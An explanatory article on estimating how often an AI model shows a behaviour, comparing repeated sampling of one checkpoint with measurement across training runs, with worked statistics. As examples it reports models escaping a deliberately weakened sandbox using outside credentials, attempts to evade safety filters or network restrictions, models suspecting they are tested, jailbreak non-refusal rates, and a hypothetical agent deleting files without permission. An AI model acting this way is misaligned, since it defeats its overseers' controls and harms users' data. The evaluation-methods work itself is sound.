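# Estimating how often an AI model shows a behaviour: repeated samples from one checkpoint versus measurements across many checkpoints

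## What the two estimates measure

A language model uses its weights, a very large set of numbers, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Before a developer releases a model, someone usually wants to know how likely it is to show a certain behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous synthesis or deleting files without permission. An evaluator can run one finished set of weights many times and count how often the behaviour occurs, which estimates how likely that set of weights is to show it. Or the evaluator can measure several models that came out of the same training, or nearly the same, which estimates what that way of training tends to produce. Because these are different quantities, the two estimates can differ even when both are accurate.

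### Checkpoints, runs and seeds

A checkpoint is one fixed set of a model's weights. Training starts from an initial set of weights, which are random if the developer builds the model from scratch, and adjusts them in many small steps to fit the data. Developers usually pretrain a large model on a huge body of general text, then post-train it to shape its behaviour, for instance by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. One execution of the whole procedure is a training run, and it produces a final checkpoint. Developers also save checkpoints during the run, which are called snapshots.

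The training recipe stays the same from run to run. It includes everything that determines the outcome except chance: the starting model, the data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and a rule about which random factors may vary. This definition comes from *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026), which treats a checkpoint as one draw from its recipe. Choi and colleagues needed the term because people often retrain models. A company that adapts a model to each customer's data, for example, runs its training again for every customer, so no customer receives the checkpoint behind the published score. Yet when they surveyed 300 such adapted models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, only three had documentation that gave results from more than one run.

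A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and the word can refer to two different things here. A training seed fixes choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing it produces a different checkpoint. A sampling seed fixes which words a finished checkpoint picks, so changing it leaves the weights as they were. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on training without labelled answers, reports the variation from both sources. Across three sampling seeds, the scores of fixed checkpoints on two mathematics tests had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.2 points. Across three independent training runs of the paper's method, scores varied by 0.3 points. The two spreads are of similar size in this paper, but that is no reason to expect the same elsewhere.

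For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues assembled ten training runs for each of five sizes of small language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs' random seeds set the initial weights and the make-up of the data batches, and each run left 154 checkpoints. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, which were the only outliers by the team's rule. Someone who had trained the 410-million-weight model once could not have told from its accuracy alone whether that run was an outlier. The training record did offer a clue, because only in those two runs did the team see sudden spikes in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

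### Three probabilities

A prompt is the input to the model. For an agent, which acts through tools such as a file system, the prompt is a task. A sample is one response to a prompt, or one complete attempt at a task, by one checkpoint. Models usually select each token at random according to the computed probabilities, so one prompt can produce many different samples. The judge is the person, program or other model that decides whether a sample shows the behaviour.

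For a checkpoint h and a prompt x, p(h, x) is the probability that a sample from h on x shows the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues call this the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A single sample shows only whether the behaviour occurred, while the probability can take any value from 0 to 1. They found many prompts for which it is above zero but below 1%. A model that refuses a request on most attempts may still comply on a later one.

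The checkpoint rate averages this over prompts from a stated distribution D:

p(h) = E[p(h, x)], with x drawn from D

The rate for checkpoint h is the chance that it shows the behaviour on a prompt picked at random from the distribution D. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines a similar quantity, but its model always outputs the most probable token, so the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. The same checkpoint can have a low rate on routine bug fixes and a high one on tasks that involve clearing disk space, so a rate has no meaning unless D is specified.

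The recipe mean rate averages again, this time over the checkpoints that a recipe R could produce:

μ = E[p(h)], with h drawn from R

This is the chance of seeing the behaviour if somebody executes the recipe afresh and gives the resulting checkpoint one random prompt.

The recipe failure probability needs one more ingredient, a bar τ, which is the checkpoint rate above which the evaluator counts a checkpoint as failing:

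β(τ) = Pr[p(h) > τ], with h drawn from R

It is the probability that a new run produces a checkpoint on the wrong side of the threshold. Choi and colleagues define it for a performance score, where low is bad, so a run fails if it scores below the threshold τ. Setting the threshold requires a judgment about acceptable risk, which data alone cannot determine.

A hypothetical coding agent sometimes deletes files without permission. Its developer runs the training recipe ten times and measures all ten final checkpoints. Nine of them delete files this way in 1% of tasks, and one does so in 21%. The mean is (9 × 1% + 21%) / 10 = 3%. A second hypothetical recipe produces ten checkpoints that each do so in 3% of tasks. For simplicity, this example assumes that these are the true rates and that each set of ten runs is representative of its recipe, although ten runs are rather few for that.

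Both recipes have a mean rate of 3%, but they expose a customer to different risks. If the limit is 5%, one in ten runs of the first recipe fails and no run of the second does. A customer who gives one checkpoint 1,000 tasks should expect about 30 with deletions under the second recipe. Under the first, the customer should expect about 10 with probability nine in ten and about 210 otherwise, so no checkpoint has the recipe's average rate. Deletions are also more likely to occur together on the same checkpoint under the first recipe. The chance that two independent tasks on one checkpoint both end in a deletion is 0.45%, five times the 0.09% under the second.

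An evaluator who received one of the nine good checkpoints could run it on 10,000 tasks and report a rate close to 1%. That rate would be correct for that checkpoint, but the evaluator could not learn from the results how the tenth run behaves.

Real training recipes do behave like this. Choi and colleagues trained one model, RoBERTa-large, many times to detect made-up answers, changing only the seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the threshold, and several of those did hardly better than guessing. The mean fell between the two groups, where almost no run scored. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which is closer to safety testing, measures how many training examples a model needs to reach a target for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. At the largest size, 72 billion weights, the one planned run needed between 2,048 and 4,096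 examples, so the number needed seemed to rise with model size. The researchers added two more seeds after seeing the results, and those runs needed between 128 and 256.

A checkpoint ensemble is a set of checkpoints that an evaluator measures separately to see how a behaviour varies. Elsewhere in machine learning, "ensemble" usually means a group of models combined by averaging their predictions or taking a vote, because the combination tends to make fewer errors than its members. If the ten coding agents voted on every deletion, the nine would nearly always overrule the tenth. The combined system might be a good product, but its rate would not measure how often training goes wrong.

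### Where the variation comes from

Seven factors can change a measured rate from one evaluation to the next. Repeated sampling of one checkpoint shows the effects of some of them and holds the others fixed.

| Source of variation | What differs | Does it show when an evaluator keeps sampling one checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Which prompts come out of D | Yes, if new samples use new prompts; no, if the prompt set stays the same |
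| Sampling of words | The sampling seed | Yes |
| Hardware and software | Chips, numerical precision, requests processed together | In part: only across the conditions in use |
| Judge error | Missed cases and false alarms | No: the same judge repeats its systematic mistakes |
| Post-training seed | Chance in the last phase of training | No |
| Pretraining run | Chance in the first phase | No |
| Data | What the model learned from | No |

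Prompts and words are the best understood of these. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the variance of a test score into one part from the draw of questions and another from the draw of answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses an example to show why an evaluator needs both. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and both always give the same answers. Rerunning the test would always reproduce B's lead, but another 100 questions would shift either score by about 5 points, so the lead is very little evidence that B is better. *New Report* (February 2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The checkpoint rate is the second kind of quantity whenever D is wider than the test.

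The effect of random sampling varies by behaviour. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated samples from the same model on the same prompt account for about 11% of the variance in the originality of ideas and 34% of the variance in their number.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always takes the most probable token. Computers round their numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them affects the last digits. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size (the number of requests that the chips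 process together). In the worst case, one model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. For the other three models, it was 2 to 5 points. Computing with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of this variation.

A customer who uses a model over the internet controls none of this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the server groups each request with others that arrive, and the size of the group can change the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says this varying load is the primary reason such services give different outputs for the same request. Repeated requests to a busy server will therefore include some of this variation, which may be absent from repeated runs on one idle machine.

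When a judge makes errors, taking more samples makes a wrong estimate look more certain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula in which the measured rate tends to (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true rate + (1 − q₀), where q₁ is the share of true cases the judge catches and q₀ is the share of harmless cases it correctly clears. If the coding agent's judge catches 90% of unauthorised deletions and wrongly flags 2% of clean tasks, the bad checkpoint comes out at 20.5% instead of 21%. The nine good checkpoints come out at 2.9% instead of 1%, and most of their flagged tasks are false alarms.

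Errors of this size occur in practice. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to refuse prompts designed to get around their safety training. The average rate was 0.528 according to an automatic judge, but 0.278 after an audit of the judge's labels. Adding a second judge can at least reveal disagreement. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three judge models to rate 141 items from a safety test. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the result, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. The paper's framework also has terms for temperature and repeated calls, but none for training runs.

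That gap matters because measuring the last three sources requires other checkpoints. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models that learn to cheat on their training rewards, treats each evaluation sample as the unit in its main error bars. The paper warns in its appendix that this can underestimate the variance from run to run, and repeats the comparisons with one score per run, which leaves four or five numbers per condition.

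Chang and colleagues separated the effects of the pretraining data, the pretraining run and the post-training seed. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 bodies of data, then gave every resulting model the same safety training under each of two post-training seeds, which set only the order of the examples. They attributed 49% of the variance in the 150 models' average non-refusal rates to the data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. The uncertainty is large (the interval for data runs from 12% to 70%), and the biggest models had only a billion weights, so the proportions may not hold for commercial systems.

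Which prompts get through depends partly on the pretraining run. After a correction for sampling noise, per-prompt rates correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, at 0.811 between models that shared only the data, and at 0.779 between models trained on different data. Repeating a pretraining run from the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic built up during training.

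Data differs from the other six sources. If a recipe draws its examples at random from a fixed pool, the draw counts as chance, and new runs will show its effect. Changing the pool itself creates a new recipe, with its own mean rate and failure probability. Choi and colleagues found that a recipe that never failed on one task failed in most runs after they adapted it to a related task.

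## Choosing which probability a decision needs

How a rate will be used determines which of these sources of variation its estimate must include. Four common decisions each require a different estimate.

| Decision | What to estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release one finished checkpoint | Its checkpoint rate | Every user gets these weights, so the rates of other runs affect nobody |
| Approve a procedure that the developer will rerun for each customer or update | The recipe failure probability and the recipe mean rate | Each rerun yields a checkpoint that nobody has measured; the mean predicts total harm, and the failure probability predicts how many customers get a bad checkpoint |
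| Predict the next version | The rates of several past versions, and the spread between runs of the current recipe | A new version usually changes the recipe as well as the luck of the run |
| Claim that a training method causes or prevents a behaviour | The difference between the mean rates of two recipes that are alike except for the method | Two single checkpoints can differ by chance even if the method does nothing |

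### One checkpoint for everyone, or one for each customer

Suppose the developer expects the coding agent to handle a million tasks. At the recipe's mean rate of 3%, the expected number of tasks with an unauthorised deletion is 30,000. But if the developer trains once and deploys the resulting model everywhere, the number will be about 10,000 with probability 0.9 and about 210,000 with probability 0.1.

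It is tempting to think that a million tasks must be enough for luck to even out. Luck does even out within a checkpoint, but all copies of a checkpoint share its rate, so more use does nothing about the difference between a good checkpoint and a bad one. If a fresh run yields checkpoint h, and h then does N independent tasks, the variance of the share of tasks that end in a deletion is

Var(share) = Var(p(h)) + E[p(h)(1 − p(h))] / N

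Only the second term shrinks as N grows. In the example, Var(p(h)) is 0.0036 and the numerator of the second term is 0.0255. The standard deviation of the share is therefore 6.2 percentage points after 100 tasks and 6.0 after a million, and it cannot fall below 6.0.

Now suppose the developer has 1,000 customers, reruns the recipe for each of them, and gives each resulting agent 1,000 tasks. The total is again a million tasks, but this time it will include about 30,000 deletions, with a standard deviation of only about 1,900. The spread is small because good and bad runs average out across customers, though not for any one customer. About 100 customers get a bad checkpoint, and their agents make about 21,000 of the 30,000 deletions. Even with ten customers, the chance that at least one gets a bad checkpoint is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

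The developer could also test every checkpoint before delivery. A short test would be enough here, because in 50 tasks a bad checkpoint would delete files 10 or 11 times on average, and a good one only once in every two tests. The procedure to approve would then be the training plus the test, and its failure probability would be the chance that training produces a bad checkpoint and the test misses it. If the behaviour occurred only once in 100,000 tasks, a 50-task test would almost never detect it, and customers would depend on the training recipe to avoid bad checkpoints.

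### The next version

A precise rate for one model can be a poor forecast for its successor. Anthropic tests whether its Claude models break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and wrote more than 1,800 scenarios, most with a task that a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

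If each version faced every scenario once, the standard error on Mythos 5.1's 21% rate is about one percentage point. Despite that precision, using 21% as a forecast for Mythos 5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of nearly seven. A forecast based on the trend depends on how the trend is extended. The rate fell by 18 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, and another 18-point fall gives 3%, which is almost exactly right. But the rate also fell by nearly half, and another fall of that proportion gives 11%. Two versions are not enough to show which rule to use, and subtracting 18 points, which happened to work for Mythos 5.2, gives a negative rate for the version after it.

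With one rate per version, a reader also cannot tell how much of the fall came from Anthropic's changes to the training and how much from chance differences between training runs. Repeating the same training recipe several times would show how much the rate varies by chance. A forecast for the next version should be at least that uncertain, and usually more.

### Claims about a training method

Suppose the coding agent's developer adds a training stage meant to stop deletions, but the stage does nothing. The developer trains one agent with the stage and one without it. Both agents come from the same distribution, and the probability that one is good and the other is bad is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. In half of those cases the stage seems to have cut deletions from 21% to 1%, and in the other half it seems to have raised them from 1% to 21%. Running each agent on another 10,000 tasks would only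 make the false conclusion seem more certain.

Researchers who study training methods have to deal with this, and retraining is usually the expensive part. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied continuing a model's pretraining on documents about how it should behave, in the hope that what it learns persists through later training. Their models choose a ship for a trading run. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, some read about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control group read the same amount of unrelated text. The researchers then taught the models to follow instructions and fine-tuned them on 8,192 example choices in which the charter and profit favour the same ship. Finally, they tested the models on choices where the charter and profit favour different ships.

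The charter-trained model followed the charter in 90% of these cases. When the researchers swapped just 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples for ones that favoured profit, the figure was 13%. Some of the gap could be luck, because the main comparison uses only one charter-trained model for each version of the fine-tuning data. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 77 points, though, and Baines and colleagues found the same sensitivity in models of three sizes and with different amounts of midtraining. Those extra models are not reruns of one recipe, but they make it unlikely that a single odd run produced the result.

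The smaller an effect is, the more easily variation between training runs could explain it. In one experiment, the researchers left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining on the charter raised the rate at which models followed those two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model. Before crediting midtraining with Gemma's 11-point increase, a reader would want to know how much the rate varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

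The way to find out with the least compute is to repeat only the final fine-tuning. In these experiments, that stage used 2 to 10 million tokens and adjusted only a small set of added weights, while the midtraining behind the main result used 190 million tokens and adjusted all the weights. Several fine-tuning runs from one midtrained checkpoint would therefore use a small fraction of the compute of several complete runs, but they would miss any variation that arises by chance during midtraining. That could matter, because in Chang and colleagues' much smaller models, the pretraining run accounted for more of the variance than the post-training seed did.

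### What developers test

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and safety, with each release. The *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results from the final snapshot with safeguards included, unless otherwise specified. For catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, Anthropic makes an exception and generally tests several snapshots during training. It then decides whether the model crosses a risk threshold based on both the release candidate (the checkpoint it intends to ship) and the trend across the earlier snapshots. This decision doesn't require an average over the snapshots.

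A trend across checkpoints is useful for questions about ability. If a score climbs throughout training and then drops at the last checkpoint, late training may have suppressed the skill without removing it. But the checkpoints come from one training process, so it is less clear whether they can stand in for separate runs.

Anthropic also makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack safeguards. It used one to test whether Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign on its own, and that version fell well short. The fully trained model refused the tasks, so testing it alone would not have shown what could happen if someone got around the refusals. In Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the helpful-only variant was more capable at such campaigns than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested how Opus 5.5 behaves when it writes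 code or operates a computer, but without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so those results describe the model more than the product.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology added in Fable. A behaviour that the safeguards block could be common in Mythos and rare in Fable, even though the weights are identical.

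Outside testers do not always get the weights that users will get. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that release's system card, notes that METR, which measures what AI models can do, tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to set an upper limit on ability. It is less helpful for estimating how often the released model misbehaves, because the later training could have moved that rate in either direction.

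For a decision about release, there is a strong case for testing only the release candidate. Users will interact with that checkpoint, and every sample taken from a different one leaves the release candidate's rate less certain. Sampling also costs far less than training a large model again. But the evaluator has to check which checkpoints users will actually interact with. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic answers with Opus 4.8 if the request is about cybersecurity and with Opus 5 if it is about biology. One customer of one product can therefore get answers from three checkpoints.

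The argument against relying on an estimate for the release candidate is that the candidate is one draw from its training recipe and will not stay the newest model for long. Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, and deleting files is one of those. A user who switched to Opus 5.5 could not have relied on even a careful estimate for Opus 5.

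These objections are weak grounds for delaying a release, because the decision concerns one checkpoint and the developer has measured it. They matter when the developer makes broader claims. A low rate on the release candidate is evidence that this model rarely deletes files, but the developer needs measurements from other checkpoints to claim that the company's training prevents deletions or that the next model will delete files as rarely.

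### What to write down before measuring

An evaluator should decide five things before seeing any results. Otherwise they can easily settle doubtful cases in whichever way gives the result they prefer.

The first thing to specify is the behaviour, in enough detail that two judges would agree on whether it occurred. For example, the definition should make clear whether it counts if the coding agent deletes a temporary file that it made itself, or if it tries to delete a customer's file and the operating system stops it.

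The evaluator also has to specify the prompt distribution, and a convenient one can hide the behaviour completely. Baines and colleagues found that their two charter-trained models discussed and endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates in ordinary chat, although one followed it in 90% of cases and the other in 13%. The difference appeared only when the models had to choose a ship. Even among those tasks, the model with the altered fine-tuning data followed the charter less often as the price of doing so rose. Models can also notice differences between test prompts and real ones. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

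Sampling settings include the temperature, the system prompt, the tools, the step limit, and whether the production safeguards are on. Each can change the rate of the behaviour while the weights stay the same.

The unit of count matters most for agents, which may produce hundreds of completions in a single task. A completion is ordinarily one stretch of model output. During internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If each task took 200 completions, and each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of containing such an attempt, about 2% of tasks would contain at least one. Comparing one model's rate per completion with another's rate per task would therefore be badly misleading.

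The last choice is which checkpoints the claim covers. It could cover one file of weights, all future runs of a stated recipe, or a family of related recipes. Baines and colleagues had to limit which checkpoints their claims covered because the smallest model they tried, with 4 billion weights, did not respond to midtraining at any dose.

For the coding agent, the note could read: "We want to estimate the share of tasks in which the agent deletes at least one file that it did not create and had no permission to delete. Tasks are drawn at random from last month's customer requests, and the agent gets one attempt at each, with at most 200 steps. It runs at temperature 1 with the production instructions and safeguards. The estimate applies only to the release candidate." If the developer plans to retrain for each customer, the last sentence should say that the estimate applies to new training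 runs of the current recipe, and the evaluator will need to test more than one checkpoint.

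## Estimating the rate of one checkpoint by repeated sampling

Once the evaluator has written down what to measure, estimating the rate of a single checkpoint takes five steps:

1. Draw m prompts at random from the distribution D.
2. Run the checkpoint n times on each prompt with the settings that users will get, starting afresh each time.
3. Have the judge mark each sample 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not.
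4. Average the n marks for each prompt, then average the m results. This is the estimated checkpoint rate.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the m prompt averages by √m. This is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's chance error. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

The procedure rests on six assumptions, and most of them leave visible signs when they fail.

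| Assumption | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts are independent draws from D | Related prompts, such as several about one customer's code, have similar rates | Use the group of related prompts as the unit in step 5 |
| The settings match real use | The rate in production logs differs from the rate in the test | Copy the production settings and run the test again |
| Attempts at a prompt do not affect each other | Outputs repeat word for word, or the agent finds files from an earlier attempt | Reset the environment and turn off stored responses |
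| The judge is right | People who check a random selection of its marks disagree with them | Correct for its error rates |
| The weights and software stay the same | The first and second halves of the test differ by more than chance | Fix the versions, or report the halves separately |
| Every attempt gets a mark | Crashes and timeouts pile up on a few prompts | Report them, and compute the rate with all of them counted as 0 and then as 1 |

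If related prompts break the first assumption, the estimate is still right on average, but the interval is too narrow. Wrong settings or a bad judge shift the estimate, and the interval does not account for this error.

### The variance formula

Suppose first that the prompt x is fixed. The average of its n marks then varies around p(h, x), the prompt's true rate, with variance p(h, x)(1 − p(h, x))/n, as for any average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes. But the prompt is itself a random draw, so its true rate varies too. By the law of total variance, the variance of a prompt average is the variance of the true rates plus the average of the variances at fixed prompts. Averaging over m independent prompts divides this sum by m:

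Var(estimate) = V/m + W/(mn)

Here V = Var(p(h, x)) is the variance of the prompt rates, and W = E[p(h, x)(1 − p(h, x))] is the average variance of a single mark on a given prompt. The number of samples per prompt, n, appears only in the second term, so the variance stays above V/m however large n becomes. The evaluator does not need to estimate V and W separately to get a standard error, because the spread of the prompt averages in step 5 already includes both sources of variance.

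### One test, three standard errors

An evaluator tests a coding agent from the hypothetical recipe whose checkpoints all delete files in 3% of tasks. The evaluator draws 100 tasks, runs the agent ten times on each and counts 30 deletions in 1,000 samples, so the estimate is 3%. All 30 deletions come from five tasks, and the agent deleted files in six of its ten attempts at each. The evaluator can calculate the standard error of this estimate in three ways, which give different results.

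| Calculation | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: treat all 1,000 samples as independent, √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) | 0.54 | 1.9% to 4.1% |
| Clustered: standard deviation of the 100 task averages (0.131), divided by √100 | 1.31 | 0.4% to 5.6% |
| Fixed tasks: √(W/1,000), with W = (5 × 0.6 × 0.4)/100 = 0.012 | 0.35 | 2.3% to 3.7% |

The clustered standard error is the right one for the checkpoint rate, because it shows how far the estimate might move if the evaluator drew another 100 tasks from D. Another draw could easily contain two sensitive tasks, or nine. With a threshold of 5%, the choice of standard error decides the outcome, because the naive interval lies wholly below 5% while the clustered interval extends above it.

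The fixed-task standard error is right for someone who cares only about these 100 tasks, such as a company that will run the agent on the same 100 scheduled jobs every night. Wang gives the example of a driving-theory test whose questions are all public. Few safety tests include every task the evaluator cares about. An evaluator who reruns a test several times and reports the spread of the scores is using the fixed-task standard error, often without meaning to.

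The naive figure is not correct for either question here. It would be correct if the evaluator had run 1,000 different tasks with one sample each, which would have been a better test. The 1,000 clustered samples give about as much precision as 168 independent ones.

Even the clustered interval is rough when so few tasks contribute. With 5 sensitive tasks in 100, the exact 95% interval for the share of sensitive tasks is 1.6% to 11.3%. If the agent deletes files in 60% of attempts at such tasks, the interval for the overall rate is 1.0% to 6.8%, so the symmetric interval in the table is too low at both ends.

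The choice between a fixed and a wider population also affects comparisons of models. Using a set of hard science questions, NIST found that pairs of models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar ones. The full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends a regression model that estimates each question's difficulty. This gives narrower intervals if the model's extra assumptions hold. Such models usually assume that difficulties follow a bell curve, which fits poorly when an agent has 95 harmless tasks and five dangerous ones.

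Evan Miller of Anthropic brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language-model testing in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. His formula starts from the naive variance and adds a correction for every pair of scores in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/N²) × Σ (s − s̄)(s′ − s̄)

N is the total number of scores, s̄ is their mean, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores s and s′ that share a cluster. Two scores on the same side of the mean add to the variance. These pair terms roughly cancel if scores within a cluster are unrelated, and each cluster counts as one observation if its scores are identical. For the coding agent, with tasks as clusters, the formula again gives 1.31 points.

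Miller's clusters were mostly groups of related questions. With real Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages and 1.10 on another reading test. For the coding agent, it is 2.4. Because the ratio varies this much, the evaluator has to compute it from the data. If several tasks come from one customer's code, the customer should be the cluster, which also accounts for the repeated samples. When a test covers several checkpoints, samples from the same checkpoint are related in the same way, and the intraclass correlation measures how closely.

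### More samples or more prompts?

With a fixed total of mn samples, the second term of the variance formula stays the same however the evaluator divides them, while the first term shrinks as m grows. One sample on each of many prompts is therefore the most precise design for a given number of samples. Estimating V and W from the coding agent's results (0.0159 and 0.0133, after removing sampling noise from V) gives these predictions for other designs:

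| Tasks | Samples per task | Total samples | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.54 |

Going from 1,000 samples to 10,000 on the same tasks gains 0.04 points. Spending the original 1,000 on new tasks gains 0.77.

New prompts are not always cheap, though. A task for a coding agent may need its own repository, tests and permissions. If a new prompt costs C times as much as one more sample, the design with the smallest variance for a given budget has

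n = √(C × W/V)

For the coding agent, W/V is about 0.84. If building a task costs as much as 100 samples, the best n is about 9, so the evaluator's choice of ten was sensible. If the tasks come free from customer logs, the best n is 1, but the evaluator still needs a second sample on some tasks to estimate V and W separately.

The ratio W/V also depends on the behaviour. NIST describes two reasoning tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid logic, on each of which a set of models averaged about 83%. On the table task, models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but the questions differed more from one another. Repeated samples therefore help more on the logic task.

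Repeated sampling helps more when comparing two checkpoints than when estimating the rate of one. If both checkpoints get the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers both scores, so its effect partly cancels out of the difference. Wang found that sampling noise is then usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator samples each answer once and ignores that the questions are shared. If the evaluator compares the models question by question and averages over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points is enough.

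### How much samples vary in practice

Scores from a single run on a small test can be very noisy. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs, with the most variation on two mathematics contests of 30 and 40 problems. The upper figure seems too high because, if the answers are independent, the standard deviation of a score on 30 problems cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The 15 may be the distance between the best and worst runs. Either way, on the 30-problem contest, the gains from several recently published training methods fell entirely within the run-to-run variation of a model without that training.

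Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. This reduces the random variation in the score on those 30 problems, but the choice of problems still contributes error. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is one twelfth and W is one sixth. With 30 such problems, the standard error is 9.1 points for one run and 5.8 for ten, and no number of runs can bring it below 5.3.

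Rerunning the same prompts also misses variation caused by wording. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, varied the phrasing and format of three benchmarks without changing their meaning, and tested five models that were among the best in early 2025. The models' scores overlapped so much that there was often no clear winner, and someone could choose the ranking by choosing the wording. To estimate how many versions a test needs, they run a cheap reference model on 100 versions and find the smallest number whose results stay within one percentage point of the full set's at least 90% of the time. The number found with an 8-billion-weight Llama model was a safe upper limit on how many versions a 70-billion-weight one needed.

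Wording matters most when all prompts share it. If all 100 tasks begin with the same instructions, a different phrasing could raise or lower every task's rate together, and clustering by task would not account for this. If users phrase their requests in many ways, the evaluator should draw a new phrasing for each task, so that this variation becomes part of V. If the product always uses the same instructions, the test should use those exact instructions.

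Refusals also vary between samples. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, sampling each model's response to each request 20 times (five seeds at each of four temperatures). A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial help, and when Larsen merged those two labels, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

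A flip rate is the share of prompts on which any of a model's samples differ, so it rises with the number of samples and is not a rate of harmful behaviour. A model that complies with a request 2% of the time will flip in about 10% of five-sample tests and 33% of 20-sample tests.

The flips were concentrated in certain kinds of request. The most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 samples for 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword afterwards, so the categories are approximate, but the difference is large. Doubling the share of copyright requests in D would probably change the measured rate more than any number of repeated samples could.

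Larsen recommends taking several samples per prompt at higher temperatures, so that the majority label usually matches the label from the full set. This is good advice for classifying individual prompts, but majority labels distort an estimated rate, because a prompt that gets compliance 40% of the time would count as a refusal. Averaging the marks, as in step 4, avoids this.

### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

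Two papers give different advice on setting the temperature to zero to reduce sampling noise. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend it, together with a fixed seed, because the score then settles after fewer repeats. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against it unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at temperature zero. The second advice is better for estimating a checkpoint's rate, because a steadier estimate doesn't help if users run the model at other settings.

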